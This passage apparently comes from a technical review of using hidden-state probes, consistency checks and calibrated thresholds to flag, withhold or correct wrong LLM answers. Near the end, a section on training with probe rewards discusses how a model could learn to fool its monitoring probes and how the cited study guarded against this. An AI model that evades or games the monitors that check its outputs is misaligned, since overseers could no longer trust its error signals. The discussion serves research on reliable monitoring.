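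- whether any step strays from the rest of the reasoning
- how many intermediate steps different solutions share

With 99 samples, the ranker was more accurate than a majority vote by 6.8% on PopQA, 8.0% on HotpotQA and 3.6% on MATH-500, in relative terms. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, it needed 18 samples to beat a majority vote over 99. None of its features uses the hidden states of the model that gave the answers, so a selection rule based on hidden states should have to beat a text-based ranker like this one as well as a majority vote. The ranker's accuracy on MATH-500 dropped substantially when its training questions came from another dataset.

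## Using internal signals to accept, check or withhold an answer

When every sample gives the same answer, a score computed from the hidden states can't select a better one, but it can help a system decide whether to accept the answer, look up evidence, ask a second model, send the answer to a person or decline to answer. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

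### From a score to a decision

Suppose an answer is correct with probability p. Compared with withholding it, accepting it gains g if it is correct and loses l if it is wrong. Accepting is better on average when p · g is greater than (1 − p) · l, which gives the rule

accept if p > l / (g + l)

The probability threshold for accepting an answer is 0.9 if a wrong answer loses nine times as much as a correct one gains, and 0.5 if the two amounts are equal. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) applies an equivalent rule to probabilities estimated from hidden states. It rates an estimator by the decisions it leads to, on a scale from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), averaged over all thresholds. When models called software tools, an estimator that used middle layers scored 0.87 and the best baseline 0.78, but for summaries of scientific papers the scores were 0.78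 and 0.77.

The rule requires a calibrated probability, which probes such as the one by Xi and colleagues can provide. A consistency check adds evidence, and combining the two results gives four cases.

| Samples | Probe score | Likely situation | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | High | The answer is probably right, though some repeated errors remain | Accept, and check a random sample later |
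| Agree | Low | The model may be repeating an error | Look up evidence or ask a different model; send it to a person if a mistake would be costly |
| Differ | High | The model often gets such questions right but is unsure of this one | Take a vote, then look up evidence if that is cheap |
| Differ | Low | The model probably doesn't know | Abstain, or send it to a person |

When the samples agree but the probe score is low, drawing more samples rarely helps. Looking up evidence is usually safer than asking a second model, which may have learned the same mistake. When the samples differ, the probe score is less useful for choosing among them, because probes are better at identifying hard questions than at ranking answers to one question.

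A question may also have no correct answer, for example because it rests on a false assumption. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested whether a single threshold could limit both wrong answers and attempts at unanswerable questions. A threshold on confidence in the answer met both limits only for some models, and for those models it kept only 12% to 31% of the correct answers. A threshold on a separate score for answerability couldn't keep the number of wrong answers low. A system that receives both answerable and unanswerable questions therefore needs both scores.

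### How the error rate changes the result

Suppose a model gives 1,000 unanimous answers, and 200 of them are wrong. A detector flags half of the errors and 20% of the correct answers, which is about what an AUROC of 0.72 allows. The table compares this case with one where only 20 answers are wrong.

| | 200 of 1,000 wrong | 20 of 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 100 | 10 |
| Correct answers flagged | 160 | 196 |
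| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 38% | 5% |
| Unflagged answers | 740 | 794 |
| Error rate among unflagged answers | 13.5% | 1.3% |

If reviewers corrected every flagged error, the number of errors would halve in both cases. But they would read about 2.6 answers for each error they found in the first case and about 21 in the second. The detector is equally good in both, so its AUROC doesn't show whether the review is worth the reviewers' time.

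A stricter threshold for review finds more errors per answer reviewed but fewer errors overall. About 23% of Qwen3-8B's unanimous FinQA answers were wrong. Wang found that 79% of the most suspect 5% of these answers were wrong, but they accounted for only 17% of all the errors in the group. Reviewing the most suspect 30% would find 60% of the errors, and 45% of the reviewed answers would be wrong. About one in seven of the unreviewed answers would still be wrong.

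### Combining two detectors

A system can flag an answer if either of two detectors flags it, or only if both do. Suppose each detector catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Errors caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 70% | 10% |
| Flag if either does | 91% | 19% |
| Flag only if both do | 49% | 1% |

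A consistency check can't detect self-consistent errors, so if it is combined with a probe, requiring both to flag an answer would miss all of these errors. Flagging an answer when either does would catch the ones the probe detects.

The same problem can arise when a second model reviews only the answers a probe has flagged. In the example with 200 errors, suppose the second model clears 80% of the 160 false alarms but also 40% of the 100 real errors. People then review 92 answers instead of 260, and about two-thirds of the 92 are wrong. But the second model lets 40 more errors through, so the error rate among accepted answers is 15.4% instead of 13.5%.

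Different detectors often miss the same errors. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested two uncertainty scores on a 72-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The scores caught 88.5% and 90.6% of the model's errors. Flagging an answer when either score was high caught 92.4%, but it would have caught about 99% if the two scores had missed errors independently. Precision, the share of flagged answers that were wrong, stayed at about 92%.

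Flagging an answer whenever any one of several scores looks suspect can produce too many false alarms. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) converts each score into a p-value, which is roughly the share of known good answers that look at least as suspect on that score. It then compares the ranked p-values with thresholds that keep the overall false alarm rate below a chosen limit.

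A third approach is to fuse the scores into one. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, fitted a logistic classifier to an entropy score and a probe's estimate of the risk of error:

fused risk = σ(a + b · entropy + c · probe risk)

Among answers with an entropy of 0, the ranking depends only on the probe. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe for Llama-3.2-3B (0.88 versus 0.81), but the probe did better for Qwen3-4B (0.89 versus 0.84). The two scores were moderately correlated, and combining them improved most results over entropy alone. The clearest exception was a hard set of medical questions, where adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help the system meet its target error rates.

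Combining a probe with other signals may add little when the probe already detects most of what they detect. On FinQA, adding four output signals to Wang's probe raised its AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03. Wang also tested having reviewers read 20% of answers, some chosen for poor output scores and the rest for poor probe scores. This did not reliably catch more errors than choosing them all by probe score. For Llama-3.1-8B, it caught 16% of the unanimous errors, compared with 26% for the probe alone.

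### Selective prediction

A system that answers some questions and declines others performs selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970 on when a classifier should reject a case. Two quantities describe such a system:

coverage = answers given / all questions

selective risk = wrong answers given / answers given

In the example with 200 errors, withholding every flagged answer gives a coverage of 74% and a selective risk of 13.5%. Plotting both quantities as the threshold moves from strict to lenient gives the risk–coverage curve. With a good detector, the risk stays low until coverage is high.

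Even a perfect detector has to withhold some answers. If a model is wrong on a share μ of questions and the target error rate is α, then

share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

as *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows. Reducing an error rate of 20% to 5% requires withholding at least 15.8% of answers.

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) measured how much of a workload a system could automate using different confidence scores. They trained a linear probe on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small model that answered 81% of the test questions correctly. About 98% of these questions came from SQuAD, where the answer is in a supplied passage. The table shows the share of answers the system could accept at each target accuracy.

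| Score | AUROC | 90% accuracy | 95% accuracy | 97% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Text classifier (random forest) | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| The model's judgment of its own answer | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

If 95% of the accepted answers must be correct, a perfect detector could accept about 85% of all answers. At this accuracy, the probe accepted nearly three times as many answers as the text classifier, although their AUROCs differed by only 0.08. As with best-of-n, the result depends mainly on the few wrong answers that the detector scores as most likely to be correct. Of the answers that the probe sent to review at this threshold, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

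A consistency check may be unable to meet a strict error-rate target at any threshold, because it must accept or reject all unanimous answers together, including the wrong ones. Phillips and colleagues found this problem with Ministral-8B on biomedical questions. With entropy scores alone, the error rate could not go below about 15% unless the system answered almost nothing. Adding the probe lowered this minimum.

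### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that gives a 5% error rate on old answers may give a higher one on new answers, simply by chance. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that allows for this:

1. Collect answers marked right or wrong that were not used to train the detector.
2. For each possible threshold, compute the error rate among the accepted answers.
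3. Compute an upper confidence limit for that rate.
4. Choose the most lenient threshold whose limit is no higher than the target.

Suppose the target error rate is 5% and the confidence level is 95%. If 3 of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is about 7.6%, so the threshold fails. If 15 of 500 are wrong, the observed rate is the same but the upper limit is about 4.6%, so the threshold passes. Even with no errors, a threshold needs at least 59 accepted answers to pass.

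Alves and Vermeersch used observed error rates without this safety margin. Their probe still met its targets in cross-validation, but a linear text classifier with a threshold set for 97% accuracy reached only 94.2%.

Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) describes two general methods for setting thresholds with guarantees. Learn-then-Test treats the choice of threshold as a set of statistical tests and keeps the risk below a target with a stated confidence. Conformal risk control limits the expected risk instead. The original form of conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains a correct one with a chosen probability, and *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) builds such sets using a score based on internal representations.

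Researchers have also applied these methods to probes. *Thought calibration* (2025) uses Learn-then-Test to set the threshold at which a linear probe stops a model's reasoning. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) trains probes on the question alone to predict the model's behavior, and acts only on confident predictions, which covered 37% of cases on average. Small calibration sets make such rules stricter. With 50 calibration examples in *Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026), the test set a stricter threshold than necessary, and the error rate was 2.4% against a target of 10%.

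These guarantees concern the average over many questions, so the error rate for a particular user or subject can be higher. They also assume that the calibration questions and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change their statistical properties. Suppose accepted answers are wrong 2% of the time on easy questions and 12% on hard ones. If 80% of the accepted calibration answers are to easy questions, the error rate is 4%. If the proportions are later reversed, the error rate rises to 10% with the same detector and threshold.

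Calibrated guarantees and thresholds often fail on new data. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that guarantees of factual accuracy frequently failed when the calibration data came from a different source. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) found that a calibrated rule for stopping a model's reasoning did substantially worse on other models and datasets. When Alves and Vermeersch applied their probe to six new datasets, it still ranked answers better than every alternative, but at a fixed threshold the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. Part of this drop occurred because the model answered only 65% of the new questions correctly. Choosing a new threshold restored 95% accuracy, but the system then accepted only 20.7% of the answers.

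If only the mix of questions has changed, one can give more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, examine how much this reweighting can guarantee. They require a minimum coverage as well as a maximum error rate, since a system could otherwise meet its error target by answering almost no questions. Their method certified 583 of 1,024 simulated settings when given the correct weights, but only 8 when it had to estimate them. None of these certificates was wrong. When they calibrated on SQuAD and tested on questions about news articles, the method certified no threshold, which is safe but leaves the operator without a usable rule.

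### Stopping or changing an answer during generation

A long answer can contain dozens of names, dates and citations, some correct and some invented. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented items as the model writes. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web to label each item as supported or not. Each probe scores every token, and an item gets its highest token score because often only part of it is wrong, such as the last digits of a year.

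On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe detected unsupported items with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. Training small additions to the model's layers along with the probe raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported items, the probe trained this way caught 72% of unsupported ones. The labels were imperfect, since in a test with planted errors the labelling process found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged items.

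At a false alarm rate of 10%, an answer with 60 correct items would have about six false flags, so stopping at the first flag would interrupt nearly every answer of that length. Highlighting the flagged items or looking them up would be more practical.

Obeso and colleagues tested stopping on SimpleQA, where answers are short. The program replaced an answer with a statement that it did not know if any token's score exceeded a threshold. Without this rule, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The rule raised accuracy on attempted questions, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this too large a loss for practical use.

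*Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for questions about images. A filter based on hidden states reduced wrong answers from 73.5% to 8.9% of all questions, but also reduced correct answers from 20.7% to 9.9%. Accuracy on answered questions rose from 22% to 53%.

Other methods use the score to change what the model writes. Chen, Hu and Hong (2026), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, score each possible next step of a solution with a classifier that reads attention heads. They average this score with the step's probability and continue from the steps with the highest averages, so an early mistake is less likely to affect later steps.

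Liu, Hou and colleagues move a model's hidden states in the direction that increases confidence in the token the model already favours. This raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy by 2 to 5 points on four sets of reasoning questions and Qwen2.5-3B's by 0.4 to 2 points, with little delay. But strengthening the favoured token is unlikely to correct an error that the model already makes with high confidence. Moving hidden states along a probe's direction may not correct errors either. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tried this on seven models and corrected none.

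### Using probe scores to train a model

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes both to prompt corrections and to train the model to make better ones. Their system for Gemma 3 12B works as follows:

1. One probe finds factual claims in a long answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false or unsupported.
2. When that estimate exceeds a threshold, the program asks the model to keep, withdraw or correct the claim.
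3. Two further probes score the model's response, one for withdrawals and one for corrections.
4. Reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored responses more likely, uses these scores together with ratings of clarity and relevance.

Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for the probes, using web search to check the claims. Scoring responses with the trained probes during the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini.

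The full system reduced unsupported claims by 58%. Ten of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer such claims in the first place, and 13 came from resolving flagged ones. The other 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made its later claims more accurate. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced unsupported claims by about 31% in the untrained model, so roughly half of the benefit did not require training on probe scores.

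Training a model to obtain high probe scores can make the probe useless. The model might learn to write text that the probe wrongly rates highly, or to raise its scores by changing its hidden states without improving the text. Prasad and colleagues prevented the second problem by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could affect the scores only through its text.

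Several results suggest that the trained model did not learn to fool the probes. Gemini's separate assessments showed that more responses fixed the problem as training went on. The model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so its improvement did not come from making fewer claims. When the researchers used the reward probes to choose among 32 responses, the choices were about as successful with the trained model's own hidden states as with those of the frozen copy.

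The probes that detect unsupported claims also still worked on the trained model. When corrections were inserted, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were unsupported, and they caught 56% of all unsupported claims. But the training did not reward the model for avoiding these probes, so this is weaker evidence about whether probes keep working when training does reward avoiding them. There are no comparable figures from before training to show whether the probes' performance fell.

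The training lasted only 360 steps, and the comparison of hidden states used one training run. Gemini provided both the training labels and the final assessment, so any consistent error in its judgments could have raised the measured result without improving accuracy. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further training might lead the model to evade the probes.

### Access, labels and upkeep

Most users of closed models can't read the models' hidden states, but they can run another model on the text. Alves and Vermeersch's text classifiers use only the passage, question and answer. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model usually detected invented items in another model's text almost as well as in its own. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses this approach to check whether a supplied text supports an answer. Its probe was much less useful for two models that made few errors. F1,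 which combines precision with the share of errors caught, was 0.76 overall but about 0.40 where only a tenth of the answers contained unsupported statements.

A probe works only with the model, layer and numerical precision used to train it. An operator who changes the model must extract new hidden states, retrain the probe and choose a new threshold. This takes little computation. *Grounding Probes* puts the extraction at under an hour per model on one data-centre graphics processor, and Alves and Vermeersch fitted their probe in under two minutes. Labelling answers takes more work wherever a program can't mark them automatically. A new task may also require new labels, since moving Wang's probes between two sets of financial questions lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16.

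The methods differ more in the computation they need per answer. A probe on the answering model adds one dot product. A verifier has to process the question and answer again, and a consistency check with eight samples requires generating eight more answers.

Operators also need to check some accepted answers, because reviewing only flagged answers can't reveal what the detector misses. Suppose the target error rate is 5%, and reviewers check 100 random accepted answers each week and raise an alarm if at least 10 are wrong. If the true rate is still 5%, they will raise a false alarm in about 3% of weeks. If the rate has doubled to 10%, they will raise an alarm in about 55% of weeks, so the operator would probably notice within two or three weeks. Smaller changes would take longer to detect or require larger samples.
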